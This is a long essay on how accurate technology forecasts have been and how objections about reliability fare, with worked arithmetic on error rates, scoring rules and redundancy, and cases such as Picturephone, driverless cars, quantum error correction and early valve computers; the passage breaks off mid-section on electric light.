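# How accurate technology forecasts have been, and how doubts about reliability mislead or inform them

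## What a technology forecast claims, and how it is scored

A technology forecast is a statement about what a technology will be able to do, what it will cost or how people will use it by a given date. Governments and companies commission forecasts to decide which research to fund, and engineers, investors and journalists make them without being asked. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) traces modern forecasting to 1945, when a committee under Theodore von Karman surveyed wartime technology for the US Army Air Forces and suggested what to study next. The RAND Corporation, which began advising the Air Force a few years later, developed two methods that forecasters still use.

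People who doubt a technology are also making forecasts. The reliability objection is that a machine will never matter because it fails too often. The infrastructure objection is that it will never matter because the roads, power lines or institutions it needs do not exist. People who make these forecasts seldom attach a date or a probability.

Arguments about how well technology forecasting works tend to rely on anecdotes. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) noted that believers list a few old predictions that look prescient, while sceptics list a few that failed badly. A better assessment requires carefully identifying what each forecaster claimed and having a rule for scoring it.

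### The kinds of claim

One sentence about the future can contain several claims: that a technology is possible, how well it will work, what it will cost, when it will arrive, how many people will use it, and what effects that use will have. Careful forecasters separate these claims. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, a RAND survey of experts, Gordon and Helmer (1964) asked when chemical control over hereditary defects would be feasible, whether or not it was accepted. They also asked when desalination of sea water would be economically useful, and when drugs that alter personality would be in widespread and socially accepted use.

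A technology can be possible long before it is affordable, as the video telephone shows. According to the foreword of *The Picturephone System* (1971), reporters watched a two-way system working between two buildings in New York on 9 April 1930. Yet in July 1964 the telephone company AT&T still could not offer the service to homes or offices. One reason, according to an item from that month reprinted in Scientific American's *First Picturephone Requires an Enormous Pocket*, was that a single picture took up the bandwidth of 125 voice calls.

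In *The Picture of the Future*, a 1969 special issue of the journal of AT&T's Bell Labs, engineers scheduled commercial Picturephone service for mid 1970 and specified a picture of about 250 lines, shown 30 times a second on a screen roughly five inches square. AT&T kept to the schedule, demonstrating Picturephone in Pittsburgh on 30 June 1970 and making it available to customers there that year, as Digital Trends recounts. The picture had the promised number of lines.

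Forecasts of how many people would use Picturephone were far too high. According to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*, company officials expected 100,000 subscribers by 1975 and a million by 1980 (Digital Trends gives 50,000 for 1975). A year after the launch, Pittsburgh had 33 sets, and in 1973 AT&T, which had spent about $500 million on Picturephone, gave up trying to sell the service nationwide. The forecasts of its effects depended on wide use, so they failed too. In 1969 Julius Molnar, executive vice president of Bell Labs, had predicted that Picturephone would displace existing means of communication before the turn of the century and make many trips unnecessary, and he hoped it would halt the growth of city traffic. He had some evidence. Users had responded very well to a trial of 41 sets at Westinghouse, and, according to NYU Poly Archives' *The PicturePhone*, Bell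 Labs' inventions had until then always found a market.

The doubters were right about Picturephone but later wrong about video calling. *On the persistence of lackluster demand* (Wymbs and Schnaars, 2004) treated the videophone as an extreme case of a new product that does not take off. An Invention & Technology article from the early years of video over the internet went further and attributed this to most people not wanting to see the person they are talking to. But *Fifty Years Into "Picturephones," CMU Revamps Original Machine With Modern Twist* (Young, 2020) mentioned FaceTime, Skype and Zoom as tools everybody had to hand.

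*Forecasting the Demand for New Broadband Services* points out that a single product is more likely to fail than the class it belongs to, because the class fails only if every product in it does. If three videophones each had an 80% chance of failing independently, the chance that all three would fail is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Real failures are rarely independent. Picturephone, AT&T's colour VideoPhone of 1992 and a wireless version of 2000 all failed, partly for the same reasons, so the true chance that a whole class will fail is closer to the chance for a single product. Still, evidence that one product will fail is weaker evidence that the technology will.

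### How forecasters work

The simplest method is to ask somebody who knows the field. The National Research Council notes that this is nicknamed a "genius forecast" and warns that it depends heavily on one person's bias. Molnar used Picturephone daily and helped run the laboratory that was about to launch it, so he had both unusual knowledge of it and an unusual stake in it. A panel dilutes individual bias, but a forceful member can sway the others, the discussion can drift to irrelevant topics, and people conform.

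RAND's Delphi method is meant to gather a panel's knowledge without a meeting. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone and anonymously. The organisers then send the experts a summary of the answers and the reasons behind them, and the experts can revise their answers. This repeats for several rounds, until the answers settle or the organisers reach a limit they set beforehand. A later RAND review counted hundreds of published Delphi studies. Their designs varied, and Daye (2018) found from RAND's archives that the design changed continually between 1948 and 1968.

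Gordon and Helmer applied the method to six panels totalling 82 people, about half of them RAND staff or consultants, who answered four questionnaires about two months apart. For each item, the organisers worked out the year by which each expert thought it had an even chance of happening. On personality-altering drugs, the panel's median year moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983, while the range covering the middle half of the answers narrowed from 66 years to 20. The experts were not necessarily converging on the truth, because the organisers had reworded the item between rounds and the panel's membership had changed. Gordon and Helmer admitted that they could only guess at the cause. Agreement also does not make a forecast accurate, and the study's picture of 1984 wrongly included a permanent base on the Moon.

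Trend extrapolation is a way to forecast without a panel. The forecaster measures how fast something has been improving and extends the trend, as people have done for decades with Moore's law, the observation that the processing power of computer chips grows at a regular rate. Some forecasters instead fit an S-shaped curve, assuming that a technology spreads slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it runs out of new users. All of these methods assume that the forces behind the past trend will persist.

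Scenarios are stories about several different futures. Herman Kahn developed them at RAND to think through nuclear war. He often started from a future without surprises and then departed from it, because he thought such a future rather unlikely. Some planners use backcasting, which means working backward from an imagined end state to find steps that could lead to it. A scenario can be very useful, but it can't be scored unless its author says how probable it is.

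A formal model is a set of equations that link causes to outcomes, for example population and investment to energy use. Computers make very elaborate models possible, but the National Research Council points out that no accepted theory of social and economic change supports them. It gives less weight to a model's specific forecast than to how the result changes when the inputs change.

In a forecasting tournament, many people answer the same precisely worded questions and the organisers score everyone. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known ones, mostly on politics and economics, and similar exercises now cover AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the forecasts from one such survey with what happened. Prediction markets are similar, but people trade contracts on an event, and the price serves as the group's probability.

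### Scoring a date

A two-year miss is a smaller error for a ten-year forecast than for a three-year one, so a fixed margin in years would not suit both. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), which Muehlhauser commissioned, scaled the margin to the length of the forecast. It counted a forecast as a hit if the event came within 30% of that length on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 1990 that a device would arrive in 2000 would therefore be a hit if the device arrived between 1997 and 2003.

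The rule is sensible, but it leaves much to the scorer's judgment. Molnar's 1969 prediction looked 31 years ahead, which gives a window from about 1991 to 2009. If we read it generously, as a forecast about video calls in general, it was correct if video calling became commonplace within that window, but people could defend dates on either side of 2009.

Scoring a forecast as a hit or a miss also doesn't show whether it was too early or too late. Signed error does, because it is the date the event happened minus the date forecast. A positive value means that the forecaster expected the event too early. A technology predicted for 1990 that emerged in 1987 has a signed error of −3 years and an absolute error of 3 years. Averaged over many forecasts, signed error measures bias and absolute error measures the typical size of the miss. Forecasts that are ten years too early half the time and ten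 years too late the other half are of little use, even though their average signed error is zero.

Signed error can be calculated only for events that have happened, so averages of it leave out the worst cases of optimism. Mullins gives the example of flying cars. Inventors had built some by 2010, so a forecast that they would exist by then was right. A forecast that they would be commonplace by then was wrong, but it has no signed error because they are still not commonplace and there is no actual date to compare with the predicted one. A forecaster whose predictions either came true early or never came true would have a negative average and appear pessimistic.

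### Scoring a probability

Scoring a forecast by its date or window treats it as certain, but forecasters are usually less sure than that. To score uncertain forecasts as right or wrong, Mullins treated a probability of 60% or more as a prediction that the event would happen and one of 40% or less as a prediction that it would not, and she excluded anything in between. "Likely", "probably" and "will" all counted the same. Under such a rule, a forecaster who said 60% gets the same score as one who said 99%.

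The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

In an invented example, Ruth gives a 10% chance that a drone company will be delivering parcels in her city by the end of next year, and Omar gives 40%. If the company is delivering by then, Ruth's score is (0.10 − 1)², or 0.81, and Omar's is (0.40 − 1)², or 0.36, which is much better. If it isn't, Ruth scores 0.01 and Omar 0.16.

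Ruth may have judged drones correctly even though they arrived. Events with a true chance of 10% happen one time in ten, and when they do, a forecaster who knew the exact odds gets 0.81. The arrival is some evidence for Omar, since it was four times as likely on his figure as on hers, but it would not change the mind of anyone who had good reason to trust Ruth beforehand. Suppose the two of them give the same figures for a hundred similar events. If 10 of the events happen, Ruth averages 0.09 and Omar 0.18. If 40 happen, she averages 0.33 and he averages 0.24. At 25 they tie. Over a long run, the forecaster whose figure was closer to the real frequency gets the better score. Each of them also does best on average by reporting an honest belief, and statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper.

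A long run of forecasts also makes it possible to check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. But a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything, as in Muehlhauser's example of a person who gives a 50% chance of heads on every toss of a fair coin. A good forecaster must also give high probabilities to events that happen and low probabilities to events that don't.

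### What to compare a score with

A hit rate is almost useless on its own, because forecasters choose their own questions. Anyone can build a good record from predictions like "in ten years the world will have more than five billion people", and weather forecasters may get better Brier scores than students of revolutions just because weather is easier to predict. The useful measure is how much better a forecaster did than a simple rule, called the baseline, would have done on the same questions. The baseline might be that nothing changes, that the recent trend continues, or that the answer is whatever a poll of educated people would have produced at the time.

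The choice matters a lot for forecasts about new technology. Suppose a device arrives in the fortieth year of work on it, and a sceptic predicts every January that it will not arrive that year. The sceptic is right 39 times out of 40, a hit rate of 97.5%, just by predicting that each year will be like the last. But the sceptic is wrong in the only year when a correct forecast would have been useful.

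Mullins calculated another possible baseline, random guessing, by assuming that an event was equally likely to fall in any year of a 59-year span. With a margin of 30% of the forecast's length on either side, a ten-year forecast covers seven of those years and has a 12% chance of a hit by luck, while a 36-year forecast covers nearly 23 and has a 38% chance. The average for all lengths from 1 to 36 years is 21%. It falls to 8% with a 10% margin and rises to 33% with a 50% margin, so equal hit rates in studies with different margins do not show equal accuracy.

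Muehlhauser did not find this baseline convincing. One reason to doubt it is that it spreads guesses over 59 years, which makes no sense for forecasts that things will stay as they are. Mullins's collection included some of these, such as the forecast that most of the world's people would still live in Asia in 2000.

### Why old forecasts teach less than one would hope

Muehlhauser studied the record to learn whether forecasts ten or more years ahead are any good. He found seven reasons why he could not learn much from it, including missing baselines.

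Some old forecasts are precise enough to score, such as a 1972 prediction that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, or a 1977 prediction that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in that year. Others are too vague. A 1964 forecast predicted that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991, and the internet meets that description in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands of people, millions or billions. Another from 1964 predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, without saying how often a reliable forecast could be wrong. Dismissing a technology as unreliable without giving a failure rate is vague in the same way.

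Some of this vagueness came from summarizing the forecasts. Muehlhauser asks what the "high-IQ machines" predicted for 2000 were meant to be. The phrase comes from the summary at the end of Gordon and Helmer's findings, but their panel had considered something much more definite, a machine that could answer the printed questions of a standard IQ test and score above 150. The weather forecast lost detail in a similar way. Its dates, 1972 to 1988, marked the middle half of the years by which individual experts gave it an even chance of coming true, and the median was 1975. Mullins's rule for date ranges measures error from the midpoint, 1980, so it would treat the forecast as five years later than the panel's median.

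Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. A 1980 report predicted that 400 cities would have passed a million people by 2000, but the researchers found two sources, neither of which gave a figure for that year. Other forecasts concerned Yugoslavia or the Soviet Union, which have since broken up. The old forecasters also hardly ever gave probabilities. If half of someone's predictions came true, that is a poor result if they were 90% sure of each and a fine one if they were 50% sure, and usually nobody can tell how sure they were.

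Muehlhauser also doubted that the forecasters had much reason to try, because as far as he could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent long-range studies ever went back to grade them. Forecasters' grades for their own work need to be read with care. In *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?* (2009), the futurist Andy Hines graded 107 forecasts for 2025 that he had helped to write in the 1990s, and gave them an average of 4.05 out of 5 for being on course. Colleagues who graded the same list gave 3.42, and Hines attributed part of the gap to words like "widespread" and "commonplace". He also holds that usefulness matters more than accuracy, and the National Research Council likewise judges a forecast by the decisions it leads to. This view has some merit, since a warning that prompts people to avert a disaster will look false afterwards. But a client who acts on a forecast relies on it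 being roughly right, and without a record of accuracy, neither the client nor the futurist can tell whether a forecast is useful or merely exciting.

His sixth reason is that the studies seldom show why one method scored better than another, because nobody assigned methods to forecasters at random. In Mullins's sample, nearly all the forecasts by expert panels came from Gordon and Helmer's study, so a low score for expert panels could equally be due to that one group of people in 1964 and the topics they picked.

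Finally, Muehlhauser was unsure how far any of this applied to the forecasts he and his colleagues make about grants, which they write quickly and often loosely. Tetlock's studies avoid most of the other problems, but most questions in his later tournaments covered only the next one to six months. His earlier project included questions that ran up to 25 years, but even among the ten-year questions, few had come due when he published his book on the project in 2005.

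Mullins searched her dataset for negative forecasts, predictions that something would not happen before a given date, and found none. Her figures therefore measure the accuracy only of forecasts that something would happen, which limits their use in assessing the reliability objection.

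## When a high error rate rules a technology out: the arithmetic

The reliability objection is an argument as well as a forecast, so it is possible to test its reasoning directly. Spelled out, it has five premises:

1. The technology makes errors at some rate per step.
2. The errors add up over a whole task.
3. Nobody can catch them cheaply.
4. The error rate will not fall enough to matter.
5. Users need better results than the technology gives.

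A doubter who quotes an error rate gives evidence for only the first of these claims. If any of the others is false, the technology may still be useful.

### How errors add up

Suppose a task takes n steps and a single wrong step spoils it. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. A task of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time when each step has a 99% chance of success, and about 90% of the time when each has a 99.9% chance.

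| Errors per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth lets a technology complete tasks ten times as long with the same rate of success. Progress can therefore look sudden to anyone who watches only long tasks. On tasks of 1,000 steps, the technology would fail almost every time at an error rate of 1% per step, but succeed more than a third of the time at 0.1%.

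The formula, which people now also apply to language models, underestimates the chance of success when errors cluster. For example, a scanner might misread 1% of lines on average, but only because one page in ten is crumpled and has ten bad lines out of 100. Nine pages in ten would then be perfect, whereas the formula predicts 37%. The formula also treats every error as fatal, though many are harmless.

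Errors can also accumulate in a machine's memory. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures given in 1952 and published in 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann considered a memory unit with a small chance of flipping its stored value in each cycle. If the chance is 1%, the unit holds the right value only about 57% of the time after 100 cycles. Eventually it is right about half the time, no better than a coin toss.

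### Catching errors

Suppose someone checks every step, catches nine errors in ten and redoes those steps. One error per thousand steps remains, so the 100-step task succeeds 90% of the time instead of 37%. Only about one step per task needs redoing, so checking accounts for nearly all the extra cost. The task costs about 11% more if a check costs a tenth as much as a step, and about twice as much if a check costs the same as a step.

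The timing of the check matters. If the same checker waits until the end, catches nine in ten of the spoiled tasks and restarts those, only 85% of the accepted results are right, and each takes 2.3 attempts on average. Errors take much less effort to deal with in work that people can divide into pieces and check as they go.

Some answers are far easier to check than to find. A machine that factored huge numbers would still be very useful if 99% of its answers were wrong, because any laptop can multiply the proposed factors and reject the wrong ones. Checking a medical diagnosis, however, may take another doctor as long as making it did. If the second doctor trained at the same school and tends to miss the same diseases, the check will also catch far fewer errors than it appears to.

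### Copies that vote

When nobody knows the right answer, one option is to run three copies of a machine and take the majority answer. If each copy has an error rate of 1%, the chance that two particular copies are both wrong is 1 in 10,000. There are three such pairs, so the majority is wrong about 3 times in 10,000, or 0.03%. For an error rate e, the exact error rate of the majority is 3e² − 2e³.

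This assumes that the vote counter never fails. Von Neumann dropped that assumption. If the counter itself errs 1% of the time, the output will be wrong about 1% of the time, however good the copies are. He then considered a machine that votes repeatedly during a long calculation. As long as each counter errs less than one time in six, repeated voting keeps the error rate stable, though not always low. For example, counters that err 8% of the time give results that are wrong about 10% of the time. Above one in six, each round of voting brings the result closer to a coin toss, so adding copies helps only below that threshold.

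But his construction tripled the number of parts for every further step in the chain, so a calculation 160 steps deep would have needed about 2 × 10⁷⁶ parts. A complete machine also has to do some work between votes, which lowered the tolerable error rate to 0.73%.

Von Neumann's better design replaced each wire with a bundle of wires. A bundle counts as "on" if at least 93% of its wires carry a signal and "off" if at most 7% do, and special units keep pushing the bundles back towards one extreme or the other. He considered a computer with 2,500 valves, each acting every five microseconds and erring 0.5% of the time, which would make about 2.5 million errors a second. With 14,000 copies of everything, it would make one error every eight hours, and 25% more copies would make it 1,600 times more reliable still. He judged this impractical with the components of his day. Valve computers didn't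 need it, because real valves failed far less often than that. So in 1952 there was already a way to catch such frequent errors, but nobody could do it cheaply.

Later theory confirmed that some such overhead is unavoidable. The computer scientist Péter Gács (1986) wrote that reliable computation with unreliable components must use massive parallelism, and that the machine must actively maintain any information it stores.

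All of these figures depend on the copies failing independently, which von Neumann himself called unrealistic. Suppose each of three copies is wrong 1% of the time, but a fifth of those errors come from a shared cause, such as a design fault, that hits all three at once. The majority is then wrong about 0.22% of the time instead of 0.03%, and adding copies cannot bring it below 0.2%. Clustered errors make a vote less reliable than the simple formula gives, although they make a chain of steps more reliable.

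### Comparing with the incumbent

A new technology is worth adopting if the value of its successes, minus the cost of its errors and of running and checking it, is greater than the same figure for what users have now. If nobody does the job now, the figure only has to be positive.

An invented example shows how the same error rate can be acceptable for one use and unacceptable for another. A clerk copies handwritten numbers into a database for 10 cents each and gets 0.2% of them wrong. A machine costs 1 cent per number and gets 1% wrong. The machine saves 9 cents per number but makes eight more errors per thousand, so it is cheaper overall if an error costs less than $11.25. For survey forms, where an error might cost a dollar, the machine costs 2 cents per number including errors, and the clerk about 10. For drug doses, where an error might cost $1,000, the machine costs about $10 per number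 and the clerk $2.10.

But the machine and the clerk can usually be used together. Suppose the machine can flag the 5% of numbers it is most likely to misread, these include nine tenths of its errors, and the clerk rereads only those. The combination costs 1.5 cents per number and is wrong about 0.11% of the time, so it is cheaper and more accurate than the clerk alone, even for drug doses. The flagged numbers may be hard for the clerk too, but if the clerk gets 2% of them wrong, the combination is still as accurate as the clerk alone and much cheaper. Someone who objects to the machine's error rate will miss uses like this if they consider only replacing the clerk entirely.

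### Proving that failures are rare

The comparison needs both error rates, and the new technology's rate can be very hard to measure when failures are rare. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so 99.9999989% of miles passed without one.

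If R is the chance of driving one mile without a death, the chance of driving n miles without one is Rⁿ, the same formula as for a task of n steps. To be 95% confident that the cars are at least as safe as people, testers must drive them n miles without a death, where n is large enough that cars exactly as dangerous as people would have only a 5% chance of doing the same. Setting Rⁿ = 0.05, with R for human drivers, gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(R), or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. For injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths, the distance is 3.9 million miles, which the same cars would cover in two months.

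These distances assume that the cars kill no one. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the cars do sometimes kill, they would have to drive 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing that they are 20% safer than human drivers. That would take the same fleet about 500 years. The human death rate used for comparison also changes over time, and was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

By June 2026 Waymo, a robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance the simplest calculation requires. But that calculation assumes no deaths, and according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell, and died after being hit by another car. Counting one death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo therefore still lacks the mileage to assess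 fatal crashes separately, as Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes. Crashes that seriously injure or kill somebody are more common, and Waymo's own figures imply that its cars had about 3 where local human drivers would have had about 58.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, objects that the RAND calculation assumes that nothing is known about a car except its mileage, although the car's makers gather a lot of evidence before it reaches the road. The calculation also assumes that conditions stay constant, and the message agrees with another engineer that they normally don't. A software update, for example, makes the miles driven before it less informative.

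The difficulty of proving reliability affects both sides of the argument. Supporters of self-driving cars could point out that Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 without killing anyone, but with 95% confidence that record showed only that their death rate was less than about 210 times the human rate. Doubters, meanwhile, can truthfully call a technology unproven for years after it has become safer than the one it would replace.

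### Quantum computing

Quantum computing is a good test of the reliability objection because eminent scientists raised a strong version of it, and the relevant theory and experiments came decades apart. An ordinary computer uses bits, which are each 0 or 1, while a quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1. For some problems, a quantum computer would need far fewer steps. Interest rose sharply in 1994, when the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum method for factoring large numbers that would break much of the encryption then in use.

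But almost any outside disturbance ruins the combinations, a process called decoherence. In *Quantum computing 40 years later* (2021), the physicist John Preskill recalls that Rolf Landauer, Bill Unruh and Serge Haroche, all very good physicists who knew decoherence well, doubted that quantum computers could ever work effectively. Haroche and his colleague Jean-Michel Raimond called the large quantum machine the computer scientist's dream and "the experimenter's nightmare". The historical sketch in *Quantum Error Correction* (2019) notes that the experiments for which Haroche later won a Nobel Prize brought such machines closer.

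They had unusually good reasons to think nobody could catch the errors. Julia Kempe's review *Approaches to Quantum Error Correction* lists the obstacles. Quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown quantum state, so a machine cannot make three copies and use the majority value. A qubit can also drift slightly instead of flipping, and Landauer noted that small drifts add up. Finally, measuring a qubit to check for an error generally destroys the state it holds.

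Shor found a way round all of this in 1995. His code spreads the information in one qubit over nine, so that no single qubit holds it. The machine then measures only how certain qubits compare with each other, which shows where an error is without revealing the stored information. The measurement also turns a slight drift into either no error or a complete error, which the machine can reverse. A panellist in *Dreams versus Reality*, a 2003 debate on quantum computing, recalled that the discovery astonished people because it seemed to violate the second law of thermodynamics.

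A code of this kind is not enough by itself, because the extra qubits and measurements introduce errors of their own. This was von Neumann's problem with the vote counter again, and it had the same answer. Several groups proved the threshold theorem, which by Preskill's account was in place two and a half years after Shor's factoring method. If every component's error rate is below some threshold, making the code larger removes errors faster than it adds them, and a computation can be as reliable as anyone likes. For the codes that most laboratories now use, the error rate of the protected "logical" qubit is proportional to (p/pₜ)^((d+1)/2), where p is the error rate of the physical components, pₜ is the threshold, and d, the code distance, is an odd number that measures the code's size. Each step up in size (from 3 to 5, say) halves the logical error rate if the components' error rate is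 half the threshold, and doubles it if their error rate is twice the threshold.

The theorem left doubters with two arguments. One was that the components would never be good enough. *Towards Robust Quantum Computation*, a doctoral thesis from 2000, gave an optimistic threshold of about one error in 10,000 operations, at a time when experimenters were working with a couple of qubits. As late as 2009, the sceptical *Prospects for Quantum Computing* noted that no experimental evidence yet supported the assumption that error rates would fall below the threshold. But the threshold itself was rising. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) puts it at roughly 0.7% to 1.1% for the surface code, a widely used design. The comparison is rough because the two figures rest on different codes and assumptions about noise, but better theory seems to have raised the tolerable error rate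 nearly a hundredfold, which a forecast based only on hardware trends would have missed.

The other argument is that errors may not be independent. In *Detrimental Decoherence* (2008), the mathematician Gil Kalai offered two conjectures about noise in quantum computers which, if true, would defeat error correction. The central idea is that errors on different qubits would be strongly linked, as they are when a shared design fault spoils a vote. The proof of the threshold theorem is sound, but only an experiment can show whether the noise in a real machine meets its assumptions.

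By late 2026, experimental results favored the optimists. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) stored logical qubits on Helios, a machine that holds charged atoms in a trap and was built by their employer, Quantinuum. They used codes that spread one logical qubit over 7, 19 or 37 physical ones. The logical error rates per round of correction were about 550, 38 and 5 in a million, so each step up in size cut errors by a factor of about 12. The comparable figure for Google's Willow chip was 772 in a million, according to Hughes (2026) in *A new record in quantum error correction*. *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (2026) reports that larger codes also reduced errors on an IBM processor. They did so on a machine that uses neutral atoms as well, according to Tech Times' *Atom Computing Runs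 First Multi-Round Error Correction on Neutral-Atom Quantum Chip* (2026).

The Helios result also shows how hard it is to measure rare failures. The rate of 5 in a million comes from three failures in 29,000 runs of 20 rounds each, and even the 68% confidence range runs from about 3 to 9 in a million. The steady improvement with code size is better established, and it counts against Kalai's argument, because strongly linked errors should have made the larger codes much less effective. Lavasani and colleagues also found no significant correlation between errors more than one round apart. Still, Helios has only 98 qubits, and errors in larger machines could be linked in ways that do not show up in small ones.

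Storing information is easier than computing with it. When Lavasani and colleagues ran operations on pairs of logical qubits, they got about 70 errors per million operations with the middle-sized code, and Helios was too small to run the largest code. The operations were of a restricted kind that ordinary computers can simulate efficiently, so a useful quantum computer also needs others. The team identified the errors afterwards from the recorded measurements, although it showed that some of its methods were fast enough to identify them while the machine ran.

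Error correction uses resources that an error rate does not measure. *The Threshold Theorem in Watts* (2026) describes a surface-code memory that needed up to about 484 control pulses per cycle just to keep idle qubits steady. A larger code's apparent advantage over a smaller one could disappear once the smaller code received such pulses too.

Quantum computers have only begun to compete with the incumbent, the ordinary computer. Rojas (2026), in *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes*, reports that a machine with 70 logical qubits did a calculation that would have taken ordinary data centres years. No supercomputer could check the answer in a reasonable time, so the researchers trusted it because of the error correction. Known useful applications need about 100 logical qubits, according to a physicist quoted in *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity*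 (The Vanguard USA, 2026). So the doubters of the 1990s were wrong to think that noise made quantum computing hopeless, and theorists had shown why within a few years. But an investor who stayed away on their advice would have missed very little useful computing over the next three decades.

Quantinuum (2026) expects a fully error-corrected computer to be available by 2029. It projects that about 30,000 physical qubits would be enough for 100 logical qubits with an error rate of one in a trillion operations. Reaching that rate would take roughly six more twelvefold reductions in error, and Helios is too small to test even the first.

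## Technologies wrongly dismissed as unreliable or unsupported

Engineers doubted electronic computers half a century before physicists doubted quantum computers, and for much the same reason. They thought the machines would have too many parts, and that the parts failed too often. Other experts dismissed electric lighting, packet switching and mobile telephones. Most of these doubters knew their subject well and had their facts right, but they made particular assumptions that were wrong.

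### Valves in computers

An electronic valve, or vacuum tube, is a glass bulb in which a heated element gives off electrons, so that one electrical signal can switch or amplify another. People knew that valves burned out. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Proof that large vacuum-tube devices would work*, a machine with more valves therefore seemed likely to fail sooner, which discouraged people from building anything that depended on hundreds of them. ENIAC, which J. Presper Eckert, John Mauchly and their team completed at the university in 1945, had almost 18,000 valves.

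If valves last 3,000 hours on average, one in a set of 18,000 will fail about every ten minutes (3,000 / 18,000 hours). If the failures come at random, only about one in 400 hour-long calculations will finish without a failure.

The doubters' division was correct, but 3,000 hours was the wrong figure for valves in this machine. ENIAC lost a valve only every day or two, according to the Computer History Museum, so an hour's calculation would finish without a valve failure at least 96% of the time. That is one failure for every 430,000 to 860,000 hours of valve use, at least 140 times the doubters' figure. No valve actually ran for 430,000 hours, which is about 50 years. The failure rate was low because ENIAC mostly used valves in the middle of their lives, when they fail least.

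Eckert knew that valves usually fail either early or late. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *J. Presper Eckert*, he used only valves that had already run long enough to show they were good, and he ran them at about a quarter of their normal voltage to keep them cooler. He also divided ENIAC into units that the staff could swap when something broke. At first, several valves still burned out almost every day, and the machine was out of action about half the time. Leaving it switched on helped, because valves tended to fail while warming up or cooling down, and the maintenance team eventually learned to fix a fault in 15 minutes.

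In early 1943 Tommy Flowers, a British telephone engineer, proposed an electronic machine to help the codebreakers at Bletchley Park find the settings of a German teleprinter cipher. The first such machine, Colossus, had about 1,600 valves. In an account quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Colossus Computer*, Flowers said the codebreakers thought valves unreliable because they knew them from radio sets, which people moved, knocked about and kept turning on and off. He had put large numbers of valves into telephone equipment before the war and found that they lasted if nobody moved them or switched them off.

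Even the 3,000-hour figure would not have ruled Colossus out. With 1,600 valves, it implies a failure about every two hours. A typical run took half an hour, so roughly three runs in four would have finished without a failure. The alternative, a machine called Heath Robinson that compared two loops of paper tape, was not very reliable either. Flowers recalled that the tape could not withstand the speed and that the counter did not always give the same answer twice.

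Doubts about Colossus affected the order of work but did not stop it. Haigh and Priestley (2020), in *Contextualizing Colossus*, found archival evidence against the popular story that Bletchley Park rejected the machine and Flowers built it anyway. On 1 March 1943 Max Newman, the mathematician in charge of the codebreaking machines, called the valve design "basically the right sort of approach". He wanted the tape machine first, as insurance against delays, while work on both continued. Flowers wrote in his memoir that the tape machine got priority because of worries about the reliability of Colossus and the time needed to build it.

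Colossus broke down often after it arrived in January 1944, but it was soon far more useful than the Robinson machines it replaced. Many valves failed in the first weeks, and a report of 23 February described the machine as "in continual repair". By 12 March it was processing about 15 messages a day, compared with one for each working Robinson. Newman had predicted an advantage of about eight to one.

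Haigh and Priestley think that people later confused this project with a real quarrel over Enigma, another German cipher. Flowers wanted valves in the new Enigma machines too, but Gordon Welchman, who oversaw them, judged the case for valves very weak and worried about using up scarce supplies. Machines with older electromechanical relays did most of the Enigma work. Doubts about Flowers's use of valves at Bletchley Park were therefore reasonable for the Enigma machines but wrong for this project in the same year.

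Even after ENIAC, some engineers doubted that computers could be reliable. In 1949 Paul Baran, a young engineer, was testing components at the company that Eckert and Mauchly had founded. In *An Interview with Paul Baran* (O'Neill, 1990), he recalled that valves and other parts failed too often, and that some valves had a "sleeping sickness" that could make them miss the first 1 that arrived after a long time in the 0 state. He decided that computers had no future and left. Engineers then traced the sickness to contamination of the valves' cathodes and corrected it. They also learned to vary the voltage during tests, which exposed weak parts before they failed in use. Baran said the experience taught him never again to underestimate how much a technology could be improved with work.

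### Electric light

By early 1879, news of Thomas Edison's work on electric light had caused shares in gas companies to fall sharply. Experts had good reasons to think that investors were overreacting. Existing incandescent lamps, in which a current heats a thin conductor until it glows, burned out too soon to be worth buying. The brightest electric lamps were too strong for an ordinary room, so engineers wanted to divide a current among many small ones. There was also no public electricity supply, and Parliament had not decided who should provide one. Hansard's *Lighting by Electricity* records the appointment of a committee that year to consider whether to let local authorities and gas companies do so.

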